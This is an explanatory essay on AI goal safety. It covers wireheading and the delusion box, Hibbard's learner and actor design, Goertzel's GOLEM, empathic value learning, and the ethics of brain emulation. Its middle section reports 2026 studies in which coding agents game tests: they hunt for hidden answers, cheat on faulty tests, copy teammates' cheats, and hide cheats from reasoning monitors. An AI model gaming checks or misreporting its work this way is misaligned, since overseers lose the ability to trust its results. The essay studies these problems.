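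Yampolskiy also discussed a danger that would remain even if no machine tampered with its reward. A machine told to "make all people happy" might fix permanent smiles on their faces by surgery, or kill everyone, since there would then be no unhappy people. He suggested giving orders in an artificial language with no ambiguity, but admitted that more formal orders create more chances for a critical error. A precise language also can't help people who don't know precisely what they want. Hibbard proposed that the machine should learn from people what they want.

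### Why an agent would fool itself

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the paper that won the Singularity Institute's prize, described an agent that takes an action and receives an observation at each step. Its history, *h*, is the list of all its actions and observations so far. A utility function *u* gives each history a number from 0 to 1, and the agent values a history by two equations:

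v(h) = u(h) + γ × (the highest v(ha) over all actions a)

v(ha) = sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao)

Here *ha* is the history followed by action *a*, and *hao* adds the observation that comes next. ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to that observation. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later utility count for less. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 two steps away counts as 0.81. The agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

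The trouble begins if *u* depends only on observations. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a *delusion box*, a program that an agent can place between the world and its own senses to change what it observes. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives their argument for an agent that maximises an observed reward. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and r the average reward, below 1, that it can earn without the box:

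value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ P × r + (1 − P)

If the box exists, an agent that uses it gets the full reward of 1. An agent that doesn't use it gets at most r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. If r is 0.7, using the box is better once P, the probability that the box exists, is above about 77%. The agent can explore until it is almost certain that the box exists, so it ends up deluding itself. Hibbard noted that Ring and Orseau's arguments were not complete proofs, but he accepted the problem and looked for a different kind of utility function.

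### Valuing the world instead of the signal

Hibbard's solution was for the agent to learn a model of the world and calculate utility from that model. The model is a program that produces observations in response to actions, with some randomness. The agent scores each candidate program by multiplying the probability that the program would produce the observations so far by a prior weight of 4^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. It adopts the program with the highest score.

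Hibbard illustrated the probability with a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the agent does. If the agent has observed 1, 0, 1, the probability of that history is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

A program that acts like a fair coin gives the same history a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If the coin program is one bit shorter, its weight is four times as large, so the agent prefers it for now. Suppose the agent has seen eight 1s after ten observations. The uneven program now gives the history a probability about 6.9 times as high, which outweighs its extra bit, so the agent has enough evidence to switch to the more complicated model.

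The agent can then base its utility on something in the model, such as whether a man called John Smith is healthy. It cannot know this for certain, so it averages over the states the model might be in:

u(h) = sum, over possible histories z of the model's internal states, of P(z | h, model) × u(h, z)

If the model gives a 90% chance that Smith is healthy, the utility is 0.9. The agent could put a photograph of a healthy Smith in front of its camera, but its history includes its own actions, so it would know that the photograph was no evidence about Smith. With the camera blocked, it would also miss signs of illness that it could have acted on. An agent whose utility depends only on what it sees cannot discount the photograph in this way.

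One of Hibbard's worked examples calculates how much reward an agent would lose by using the delusion box. The environment holds a value, true or false, for four steps and then picks a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. If it observes the environment, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it turns on the delusion box, it can no longer follow the real value and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

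This works only because the environment is uncertain. If the value followed a fixed schedule, an agent that had learned the schedule could guess correctly without observing anything. It would gain nothing from the box, but it would also have no reason to keep observing. Hibbard thought this exception mattered little in practice because the physical universe is not predictable in this way. He also demonstrated the result in only two examples and did not prove it for a broad class of agents.

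Everitt and Hutter accepted that an agent of this kind has no incentive to alter its reward signal, but showed that basing utility on the state of the world is not enough. An agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function could still score whatever the sensors report, and the agent would again do best by deluding itself. The function has to ignore the state of the sensors. They also pointed out that people must write the function by hand, in terms of a model that the machine has learned. If the model is a neural network, finding what represents "John Smith" in it may be hard, and finding what represents "healthy" may be harder. Hibbard had acknowledged that a description might not match anything in the model, in which case the agent would fail or have to keep searching.

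### One agent to learn and another to act

People cannot write down their own values accurately, so Hibbard wanted a machine to learn them. That requires a powerful machine, but a powerful machine is unsafe until it has learned human values. He therefore divided the work between two agents, a learner (π₆ in his notation) and an actor (πₘ).

The learner only builds a model of the world, including every person in it. It needs to see how people respond to actions, so many separate AI systems at about human level talk to people while the learner watches. At the end it reports its model. Hibbard proved that it would report accurately, because its only measure of success is how well the model fits past events, which the report cannot change. The learner also makes no predictions about what people will do with its report.

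Everitt and Hutter give an example of what can go wrong when one agent both learns its goal and acts. A chess machine assigns a two-thirds probability to losing being worth −1 and a one-third probability to its being worth 1. The expected value of losing is therefore −1/3, so the machine should avoid it. But it can lose on purpose and set its sensor to show a reward of 1. The evidence then favours the view that losing is good, and by that standard the machine's loss is worth 1. They propose forbidding actions that would distort the evidence like this. Hibbard's learner avoids the problem because it doesn't act.

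The actor uses the learner's model to choose what to do. For each possible future, it shows the model of each person an interactive picture of that future and gets a rating from 0 to 1. The modelled people can rate far more futures than real people could consider. The actor then combines the ratings into a utility function and acts to maximize it.

The ratings come from people as they were when the actor started. If the opinions of future people counted, the actor could raise its score by changing people until they were easy to please. The actor also counts only people who were alive at the start, because otherwise it could raise its score by creating many contented new ones. But values change and children are born, so Hibbard wanted the actor to update its list of people and their values regularly. The update would be a fixed part of the design, not an action the actor chose. He admitted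 that updating carried risks, and that his earlier proof that an agent would not change its own utility function did not cover it.

### Computing, asking and averaging

Hibbard proved that the learner could find its model in a finite time, which is an advance on AIXI. A program that lists everything observed so far always fits perfectly. If that program is n bits long, no program longer than that can beat its score, so the learner needs to search only programs of up to n bits. But if n is only 1,000, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ programs to check, so a real system would have to approximate. The proof doesn't show whether an approximate learner would be safe. The design also assumes a large number of safe, human-level AI systems to do the talking, which nobody had in 2012.

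Hibbard conceded that the modelled people would rate a future by looking at it, without living in it, and that human preferences do not meet the consistency conditions for a utility function. A rating could also depend on what the person looked at. His main reassurance was that every sane person would give human extinction nearly the lowest possible rating, so the actor would not cause it. That reassurance holds only if the actor predicts the extinction correctly and the modelled people notice it in what they are shown.

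Hibbard combined the ratings by passing each one through a curve that rises more slowly towards the top and then averaging the results, so that helping an unhappy person counts for more than helping a contented one. He didn't specify the curve, so the table uses f(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x², with invented ratings.

| Ratings of a possible future | Plain average | Average after the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.545 |
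| Two people, both 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 100 people, 99 at 0.9 and one at 0 | 0.891 | 0.936 |
| 100 people, all at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 |

The curve favours the equal outcome for two people, but for 100 it favours giving one person the worst possible life so that the other 99 can be slightly better off. A steeper curve would protect that person, but someone would have to choose how steep. The numbers also may not be comparable between people. One person's 0.8 could be another's 0.5, and people who use the whole scale have more influence than people who stay near the middle.

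Hibbard did not claim to have proved the actor safe, but his companion paper, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, offers a way to inspect such a design before using it. The same learner supplies a simulated world, a proposed agent runs inside it, and designers explore the future that the agent brings about. Because an agent that understood its situation might try to bribe the people watching, Hibbard required the simulation to finish before anyone looked at it, and gave the agent no utility for anything after the simulation ended. He thought the greatest risk was that users would be tempted to let the agent act for them in the real world.

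### Hibbard and Russell

Seven years later Stuart Russell published *Human Compatible*, which recommends three principles for beneficial machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Hibbard (2019), in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, matched each principle to part of his own design and took the agreement as "a form of vindication" for a largely forgotten paper. Russell had even suggested that people could watch films of possible future lives and say which they preferred.

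Hibbard's design closely matches Russell's on the objective and on learning from people, but less closely on uncertainty. Russell wanted a machine that remains unsure while it acts, because such a machine has a reason to let people correct it or switch it off. Hibbard's actor starts only after the learner has selected the single most probable model. That model contains some randomness and the actor keeps updating it, but Hibbard did not use uncertainty as a reason for the machine to defer to people.

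He acknowledged that nobody could compute the paper's design in practice, that he had not cited the existing research on inferring preferences from behaviour, and that the curve for helping dissatisfied people was "a hack", though he knew of no good theoretical alternative.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

Developers now train many AI agents with the kind of signal Hibbard warned about. A coding model earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, which is evidence but not proof that the program works. Exploiting flaws in the grading to earn the reward is called *reward hacking*. It is usually milder than wireheading, because the model exploits the test without tampering with the reward mechanism. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, most of the agents whose motives investigators classified were targeting the program that scored their work.

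Locking the answers away, as Lenat did with Eurisko's reward code, keeps cheating from succeeding but does not prevent attempts. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave frontier models hard programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover them. The models searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected the database behind that history, and combed the file system for hidden tests. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut from training environments where answers did leak.

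More training on the same reward may not help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models in simple text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Frontier models earned high rewards but failed the hidden objective in several of them. Reinforcement learning on smaller models did not fix this, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

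*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, which consists of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that valued a working program would have left the faulty test failing or reported it. Of the agents working alone, 93% did not cheat.

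Small changes to the measure of success had large effects. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. In an otherwise similar team setting without that sentence, 4 of 68 did. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection, since an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, and that seeing a cheat also shows them how to do it.

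These were all programming tasks with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. They also found cheats in submitted code that the model's written reasoning left out or presented as legitimate, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss them.

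Vaid's results also bear on Yampolskiy's suggestion that a network of machines might keep its members honest. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Three rounds after the first cheat could spread, 30% of agents were cheating if the honest ones stayed silent and 12% if they posted warnings. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% did so if the system had already accepted the cheat before the warning.

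## Can a machine keep good goals while it changes, or learn them from others?

A machine that measures its success correctly can still lose its goal if it rewrites its own program. After many revisions, it can end up with a different goal that nobody intended. Ben Goertzel (2008) called this "goal drift" in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*. In the special issue, Goertzel, the chair of AGI-12, proposed a machine that would protect the goal it started with. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov, the other AGI builders with a paper in the issue, instead proposed a machine that would start without a settled goal and learn one from others.

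### GOLEM

In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) presented a "Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture", a framework that surrounds another AI system and controls how that system changes. He had set out the parts of such a framework in a blog post, *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010). The post does not use the name GOLEM, but it has the same aim and is probably an early version of the design.

| Part | What it does | Can the machine change it? |
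|---|---|---|
| Goal Evaluator | Scores each possible future, including the machine's own future program, by how well it fulfils the goal | No |
| Historical Repository | Stores the machine's past states and actions, and facts about its surroundings | It only records |
| Operating Program | Controls what the machine does now | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely a given program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
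| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given measure | Yes |
| Tester | Checks how well a Predictor would have forecast past events | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the Searcher to find better Searchers, Predictors and Operating Programs, and divides computing time between these searches | No |

In one cycle, the Searcher proposes a new Operating Program. The Metaprogram has already chosen a Predictor for its results in the Tester's checks. This Predictor estimates where the new program would lead, and the Goal Evaluator scores those futures. The Metaprogram then adopts the program with the highest expected goal achievement, which is expected utility calculated from the Goal Evaluator's scores. In an invented example, the machine runs a hospital pharmacy and is considering two new programs.

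| Possible future | Score | Current program | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients get the right medicine, framework intact | 1 | 60% | 80% | 5% |
| Half of them do, framework intact | 0.5 | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| All of them do, Goal Evaluator bypassed | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| None of them do | 0 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| **Expected goal achievement** | | **0.75** | **0.85** | **0.145** |

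Candidate B is the best pharmacist, but the Metaprogram picks A because Goertzel made preserving the framework part of the goal. A future without the Goal Evaluator therefore scores badly, however well the patients do.

### What Goertzel argued and what he proved

Goertzel called a machine "steadfast" if it keeps pursuing the same goals over a long period. He later also counted a machine that stops acting altogether, which makes sense if the aim is to avoid harm. He thought it very likely that someone could prove his design steadfast, provided that the framework is part of the goal, the Goal Evaluator works correctly, and nobody interferes with the hardware.

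He got partway through a proof, turned to more practical work, and published the idea as a conjecture. The 2014 paper gives only "an informal but careful argument" that GOLEM may be able to keep its goals while becoming radically more intelligent. The argument also needs an accurate Predictor, but the Tester can only check forecasts against the past, and a radically new program might do things unlike anything in the Historical Repository.

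A reader said that the first thing to prove was that such a machine would not wirehead itself. Goertzel answered that it could wirehead itself only by changing the framework or the Goal Evaluator. A proof that neither changes would therefore rule out wireheading. That is right, but the goal could still stop matching the machine's model of the world, a problem Yampolskiy also raised. A better Predictor might describe the pharmacy in terms that the fixed Goal Evaluator can't interpret.

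The design would also need enormous computing power, because the machine has to search simultaneously for programs, ways of predicting their effects, and better ways of searching. Goertzel said in 2010 that it was too inefficient to be practical, and in 2012 that it might never be feasible to build. He noted that shortcuts in the search would reduce the computing power needed, but he did not know how strong the assumptions behind a proof would then have to be.

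### If the evaluator is wrong

The framework protects whatever goal the machine has. In the pharmacy example, if the Goal Evaluator mistakenly gave the third future a score of 1, Candidate B's total would rise to 1.0. The Metaprogram would adopt it, and nothing would then check the machine's later goals. If the evaluator worked perfectly but the original goal was bad, the machine would pursue that goal with growing skill, whereas an ordinary machine might drift away from it.

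Goertzel took the title of his post from a friend's joke that the machine needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its goals. He thought a good parent could probably keep the machine steadfast, and that the hard problem was keeping the parent's advice good as the world changed. Someone has to update the details of a goal while preserving its spirit, which he admitted is very subjective. An evaluator built on the same plan would need a parent of its own, and the series has to end somewhere, perhaps with a human, some fixed code or a computer's summary of what people collectively want.

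He was most interested in the last of these. But people's wishes would change as they dealt with a superhuman machine, and the evaluator would change with them. He therefore expected such a system to move away from humanity's original goals in ways nobody could predict, even if it always followed its evaluator.

### Rewards as a way to start learning

In *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, Potapov and Rodionov (2013) doubted that anyone could write a safe goal in advance, because such a goal would have to refer to things like human welfare, and a new machine has no concepts for them. Simpler goals are dangerous too, since even a machine built only to be curious has reasons to gather computing power and protect its source of reward.

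They took AIXI as their example. In simplified form, it picks the action that begins the plan *p* with the highest value of

sum, over all programs q that fit the history, of 2^(−l(q)) × V(p, q)

Here *q* is one of the programs that could be producing the agent's observations, l(q) is its length in bits, and V(p, q) is the total reward that the plan would earn if *q* were the true world. Such an agent may wirehead even if people hand out the rewards carefully. Designers also can't easily tell the agent to value healthy people instead, because *q* is one program for the whole world and may not have a separate part that represents a healthy person.

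Potapov and Rodionov therefore wanted rewards only to get the learning started. The agent would work out which states of the world the rewards had been pointing to, and then pursue those states. To find states, it divides its history into pieces and looks for a shared representation *S*, plus a short description qᵢ of each piece, that make this total as small as possible:

l(S) + l(q₁) + l(q₂) + … + l(qₙ)

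Suppose, with invented figures, that describing 1,000 pieces separately takes 100 bits each, or 100,000 bits in all. If a 5,000-bit representation captures what they have in common, and each piece needs only 20 more bits, the total falls to 25,000. The agent uses the short descriptions as states and attaches values to them. As it learns more, it builds further levels of representation on top of them.

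Potapov and Rodionov rejected Hibbard's plan to let a machine finish learning human values before it acts, because new people with unknown values keep arriving. They also thought the delay unnecessary, since an infant machine doesn't understand enough to make dangerous plans and people could correct its values as it grew, as parents do with children. They admitted that nobody could give a theoretical proof that this was safe. Its safety depends on the machine's values developing at least as fast as its abilities, and they gave no way of ensuring that.

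### An agent that remembers its lessons

Potapov and Rodionov tested the first part of the idea in a tiny simulated world with ten levels of five states each. The agent moves up through the levels and then returns to the start. Every move earns an ordinary reward between 0 and 1, but one state on the last level is dangerous, and a teacher subtracts 100 whenever the agent passes through it. After a training period, they replaced all the ordinary rewards with new random ones. For two of the three kinds of agent, the teacher also stopped giving penalties.

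The agent learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the future reward from taking action *a* in state *s*, by a standard rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward it has just received, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, α sets the speed of learning, and γ is the discount on later rewards. When the lessons end, one kind of agent stores its estimates as Q′ and from then on replaces *r* in the rule with

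r + (1 − γ) × γₘ × Q′(s, a)

where γₘ sets how much the old lessons count. For example, let γ be 0.9 and γₘ be 1, and suppose the agent remembers the dangerous action as worth −50. A new reward of 0.9 for that action then counts as 0.9 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1. The agent keeps avoiding the action although nobody punishes it any more.

The table gives the average reward per action, including the teacher's penalty even where the agent no longer received it. The paper's figure for "bad states" is in brackets.

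| Simulated world | Teacher stays | Teacher leaves, lessons not stored | Teacher leaves, lessons stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions have certain results | 0.48 (2.1%) | 0.0 (30.2%) | 0.43 (2.1%) |
| Actions have uncertain results | 0.073 (9.2%) | −1.14 (78.4%) | 0.076 (8.9%) |
| Uncertain results, regular layout | 0.16 (3.1%) | −0.85 (60.0%) | 0.17 (2.1%) |

The percentages can't be shares of all actions. With ordinary rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 100, an average of −1.14 means the dangerous action made up only about 1% to 2% of actions. By both measures, though, the agent with stored lessons did about as well as the one whose teacher stayed. Potapov and Rodionov said they had expected this. The agent only had to remember a danger that the teacher had already marked, which is much easier than recognising a new one.

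### Working out what others want

Constant teaching would be hard to keep up, so Potapov and Rodionov preferred an agent that works out other agents' values for itself. AIXI could in theory discover that its world contains people with goals, but it would have no reason to adopt those goals. They gave their agent a model of the world with separate places for other agents:

world = environment + (program and history of agent 1) + … + (program and history of agent N)

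If N is 0, this is ordinary AIXI. They called the format an "ethical bias" because it makes models containing other agents shorter and easier to find. The name is too strong for the format alone, since a fraudster also benefits from knowing what other people want. The ethical part is the next step, in which the agent adds the other agents' values to its own.

An agent can tell whether it is alone by comparing how many bits each kind of model needs to describe its history. In an invented case, a model without a second agent takes 1,000 bits to state and 2 bits for each step of history. A model with a second agent takes 5,000 bits to state but only 0.5 bits per step, because it predicts events better. The second model's total becomes shorter after about 2,700 steps. By 10,000 steps it needs 10,000 bits, while the first needs 21,000. Because AIXI favours shorter models so heavily, the agent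 is then practically certain that it is not alone. Potapov and Rodionov found the same pattern in their simulations, but they compared models they had written themselves and did not make the agent find them.

To find out what the other agent values, the first agent repeats one action in a given state and counts how often the world returns to that state. It then does the same with another action. If the other agent is pursuing its own reward, it should return to that state more often when the first agent takes the action it prefers.

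Suppose a household robot can open or close a window whenever its owner is in the kitchen. The owner comes back 30 times while the robot keeps opening it and 10 times while it keeps closing it. Dividing each count by 40, the robot estimates that the owner values opening at 0.75 and closing at 0.25. If the robot's own rewards are 0.4 for opening and 0.6 for closing, it adds them to these estimates, gets 1.15 and 0.85, and opens the window. In the simulations, the second agent earned almost as much with a partner that estimated its values this way as with one that received its rewards directly. It earned least with a selfish partner.

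The method measures how people behave, which can differ from what they value. Someone may return to a place because they work there, or because they are addicted to something in it. The robot also has to repeat an action to learn that it is unwelcome, which would be unacceptable if the action were dangerous.

### Whom should it learn from?

Potapov and Rodionov assumed that the other agents were "mature" and had perfect values. Without that assumption, the learner needs some way to choose its teachers, but it can't judge their values before it has good values of its own. Nor can it rely on how competently they pursue their goals, since a burglar can be as competent as a nurse. Other machines would also count as agents, and the AI agents in Vaid's experiments readily copied a teammate's cheating once the system had accepted it.

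Potapov and Rodionov end the paper without knowing what should count as an agent or how to combine the values of agents who disagree. They also ask whether a universally empathic machine might find that the universe itself fits the model of an agent, adopt its goals, and be unsafe as a result.

So GOLEM can lock in a mistake that its designers make at the start, while the empathic agent can learn new mistakes from others. But the empathic agent could also keep an early bad lesson, because Potapov and Rodionov wanted values learned at the lower levels to stay fixed as the agent built new ones above them. And GOLEM would also learn from people if its evaluator followed their changing wishes.

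### Goertzel and the Singularity Institute

Goertzel had designed a machine to keep its goals, but he did not think AGI was too dangerous to build without a proof of safety. In October 2010 he criticised the Singularity Institute for suggesting that it was, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010). "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without such a proof will very probably end the human race.

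According to the essay, which IEET also published, he had held the title of director of research at the institute, and in 2008 the institute and his company Novamente had provided the first money for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. By 2010, people influenced by the institute were writing to say they hoped OpenCog would fail, so that it wouldn't kill everybody.

Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. But he thought human values were fairly robust, and that a sudden leap in machine intelligence was unlikely before a system had clearly reached the level of a very intelligent person. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGI. He wanted researchers to build simple systems such as "artificial toddlers", study their ethics as well as their abilities, and use the results to decide what to do next.

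Goertzel debated the subject with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, in the months before the Oxford conferences. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel complained that whenever he asked for the argument behind the Scary Idea, people told him that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He considered this irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and he himself planned to give a roughly human-like system friendly-looking goals and raise it with care. Muehlhauser conceded that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that he knew of no published argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him.

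*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses Bostrom's theses. Goertzel allowed that any level of intelligence might be compatible with any goal in principle, but he thought the two would be closely linked in practice, a view he called the "Interdependency Thesis". For example, he thought a superintelligence that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would probably lose that goal through contact with the real world and end up with a less idiotic one. One reader replied that plenty of people happily devote their lives to mathematics such as pi.

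GOLEM is hard to reconcile with this thesis, because Goertzel expected the framework to work for a broad range of goals. If it did, someone could use it to build a superintelligence that kept a stupid goal indefinitely. He could answer that GOLEM might never be practical, but then it would also offer little reassurance that a machine would keep good goals.

Muehlhauser mainly replied that intelligent systems make plans instead of following fixed rules, so a superhuman machine would find ways around any rules that got in the way of its goal. Neither man persuaded the other. Goertzel remarked that reason was "far weaker than intuition" on both sides, including in his own belief that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He added that a rough intuition is enough to start a project but not to stop someone else's. That fairly describes how research works, but it doesn't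 show that the project is safe.

### Later work

Neither design seems to have led to a working system. Potapov and Rodionov called their models a starting point that nobody could apply directly. Potapov later worked at SingularityNET, one of Goertzel's organisations, and helped him run an AGI conference.

MIRI pursued the proof that Goertzel had left unfinished. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) borrowed his phrase about an AGI that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. They studied agents that change themselves only after proving that the change is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so such an agent has trouble proving that a successor that reasons as it does is safe. They showed that,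 under certain assumptions, their agent could still justify minor changes to itself.

Goertzel (2020) had grown more doubtful about fixed goals. He suggested that an extremely powerful machine, after many rounds of improvement, might keep the spirit of its goals. But he knew of no reason why the goals of the first AGIs, which would be like ours, would not drift radically.

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) rejected the outside guardian and the parts the machine can't change, both of which his 2010 design had relied on. He now thought that an advanced system would adapt its flexible parts to get around the fixed ones, or bribe someone to change them. Muehlhauser had told him something similar in 2012. Goertzel instead proposed "metagoals", goals about how the machine's other goals may change. One kind keeps those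 goals stable and another lets them change gradually, though he only sketched the proofs.

In 2026 he went further and asked what would happen if someone deleted the written statement of a machine's goal. Goertzel, in *Goals That Grow Back*, says that a machine truly possesses a goal only if its memory and habits would rebuild it. Repair can then keep drift within limits. Suppose each change to the machine moves it one unit away from its goal, and repair halves the existing distance before the next change:

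new distance = 0.5 × old distance + 1

The distance goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and never reaches 2, however many changes follow. Without repair, it would be 1,000 after 1,000 changes. Goertzel planned to measure such recovery by damaging copies of his current AI agents and watching whether their goals returned, but he had not yet run the experiments when he wrote. A reader pointed out that the measure doesn't distinguish damage from justified correction, so a machine with a deeply held bad goal could recover that goal after being corrected.

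## What would be owed to a simulated brain?

Goertzel's plan to damage copies of his AI agents would need a defence if the agents could suffer. Most papers in the special issue treat machines as a possible danger to people, but Müller suggested briefly in his editorial that an agent with real goals might itself deserve moral concern. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, asked what harm people might do to machines. He chose the machine for which this worry is easiest to take seriously, a working copy of a brain, since the original could certainly suffer.

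### What an emulation has to copy

To make a whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a brain's structure and build a software model of how its parts work. Events in the model would have to cause one another in essentially the same way as events in the brain. Researchers would need to understand how the brain's parts behave, but not how the brain produces thought.

The plan works only if some manageable level of detail is good enough. Programmers can leave out individual molecules if a model of cells and their connections captures everything relevant; otherwise, the job becomes far larger. Sandberg had discussed feasibility in Thessaloniki in 2011, and in 2014 he still held that nobody could know in advance whether such a model would be enough, whether scanners can detect the features that matter, whether computers can run the result, or whether software can have a mind at all. Chomanski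 (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's view that emulation is a way of testing these assumptions.

Researchers would probably emulate animal brains first because these are smaller, simpler and easier to obtain than human ones. An emulated worm or insect would raise few legal questions, since even strict laboratory rules hardly restrict what researchers do to invertebrates, but an emulated mammal would raise more. In an interview for Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg described pinching the tail of a laboratory rat, which squeals and runs away. Animal research rules strictly limit such treatment. He then imagined putting on virtual reality gloves and pinching the tail of an emulated rat, and asked whether that would be as bad.

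### Could it suffer?

The answer depends on what suffering is, and philosophers disagree about that.

| View | Could an emulated rat suffer? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism: a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of | Yes, if the emulation copies the right processes | Pinching its tail is as bad as pinching a real one |
| Consciousness needs living tissue, or something else that software lacks | No | The emulation itself cannot be wronged |
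| Eliminative materialism: everyday words such as "suffering" may not match anything in the brain | Nobody can say yet | People should be slow both to ascribe suffering to software and to deny it |

Ethical theories also disagree about whether an animal's suffering matters for the animal's own sake. On what Sandberg called indirect theories, it doesn't, and cruelty to animals is wrong only because of its effect on people. On these theories, how an emulated rat is treated could matter even if it felt nothing, because an experimenter who got used to making it squeal might become more callous towards humans.

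The case for the first view starts from the fact that brain cells obey physical laws. Mathematics can describe what the cells do, and a computer can solve the equations to any desired precision. But this shows only that a computer could calculate what a brain does. Searle had remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and on his view a simulation of pain need not hurt anybody either. In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum questions the theories that emulation relies on. Signals in the brain keep changing between electrical and chemical form, and he suggests that consciousness might arise from this exchange and from the particular material involved. If so, an emulation could be conscious only if it copied the brain in much finer detail than supporters of emulation expect.

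Sandberg replied that people have only ever been flesh and blood, so the fact that nobody has experienced suffering as software is no evidence that it can't happen. He did not try to prove these philosophers wrong. He hoped to test the assumptions, but building an emulation might not settle the matter. A failed emulation would count against the idea that software can do what brains do, but a perfect one would react to a pinch as if it were in pain whether or not it felt anything.

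### Treating the copy like the original

Sandberg therefore proposed a rule for acting without an answer, which he called a principle of analogy. People should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly, unless they have evidence against this. He argued that it is better to waste some effort being gentle with an unfeeling program than to torture an animal by being cruel to a program that feels.

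The comparison can be put as a condition. Let *p* be the probability that the emulation can suffer, *H* the harm done by mistreating it if it can, and *C* the cost of treating it well. Care is worthwhile if

p × H > C

If the harm is 200 and the burden of taking care is 1, both invented figures, care is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.5%. A firm sceptic might still put *p* lower, but would have to be very confident.

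Sandberg's rule is more cautious than this calculation. If there is a 10% chance that an emulated rat can suffer, the calculation gives its pain a tenth of the weight of a real rat's, whereas the rule gives it full weight. The rule is easier to apply because nobody has to agree on the probability, but it does more harm if the caution proves unnecessary. If it made work on emulations as slow and costly as work on animals, some laboratories might keep using animals, which certainly do suffer.

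In the discussion thread *Ethics of brain emulation*, a reader of Sandberg's draft had trouble taking it seriously because it was about suffering in software but never defined suffering. The rule partly avoids this problem, because an experimenter can know how the law requires people to treat a rat without having a definition of suffering.

### An emulated rat in the laboratory

Suppose a laboratory wants to use an emulated rat to test whether a new drug stops epileptic seizures. Under Sandberg's rule, the experimenters would have to justify the experiment as they would one on live rats. They would use as few runs as possible, relieve pain where they could, and stop a run if the rat's distress passed an agreed limit. They would also have to consider the rat's life between experiments, because an empty virtual cage could be extremely monotonous.

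Software would give researchers options that no animal laboratory has. They could save the rat's state just before a seizure, then run one copy with the drug and one without. Since both copies start identical, fewer runs might be enough. They could also block pain completely. Sandberg thought virtual painkillers could be far better than real ones, because a programmer can leave out the signals that correspond to pain. That would not help in testing a painkiller, which requires measuring pain, and it would leave fear and hunger in place. Restoring the rat from an earlier backup would remove its memory of a bad experience, but the experience would still have happened.

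Sandberg's simplest example of evidence that the emulated rat felt nothing was electrical activity unlike anything in a real rat, which would suggest that the emulation was a poor copy. He thought activity like an epileptic seizure also probably meant no consciousness, but found that case more worrying. Early emulations are likely to be poor copies, though, and comparison with a healthy rat is least useful for these. They might feel nothing, or they might be in a kind of distress that no real rat has ever been in.

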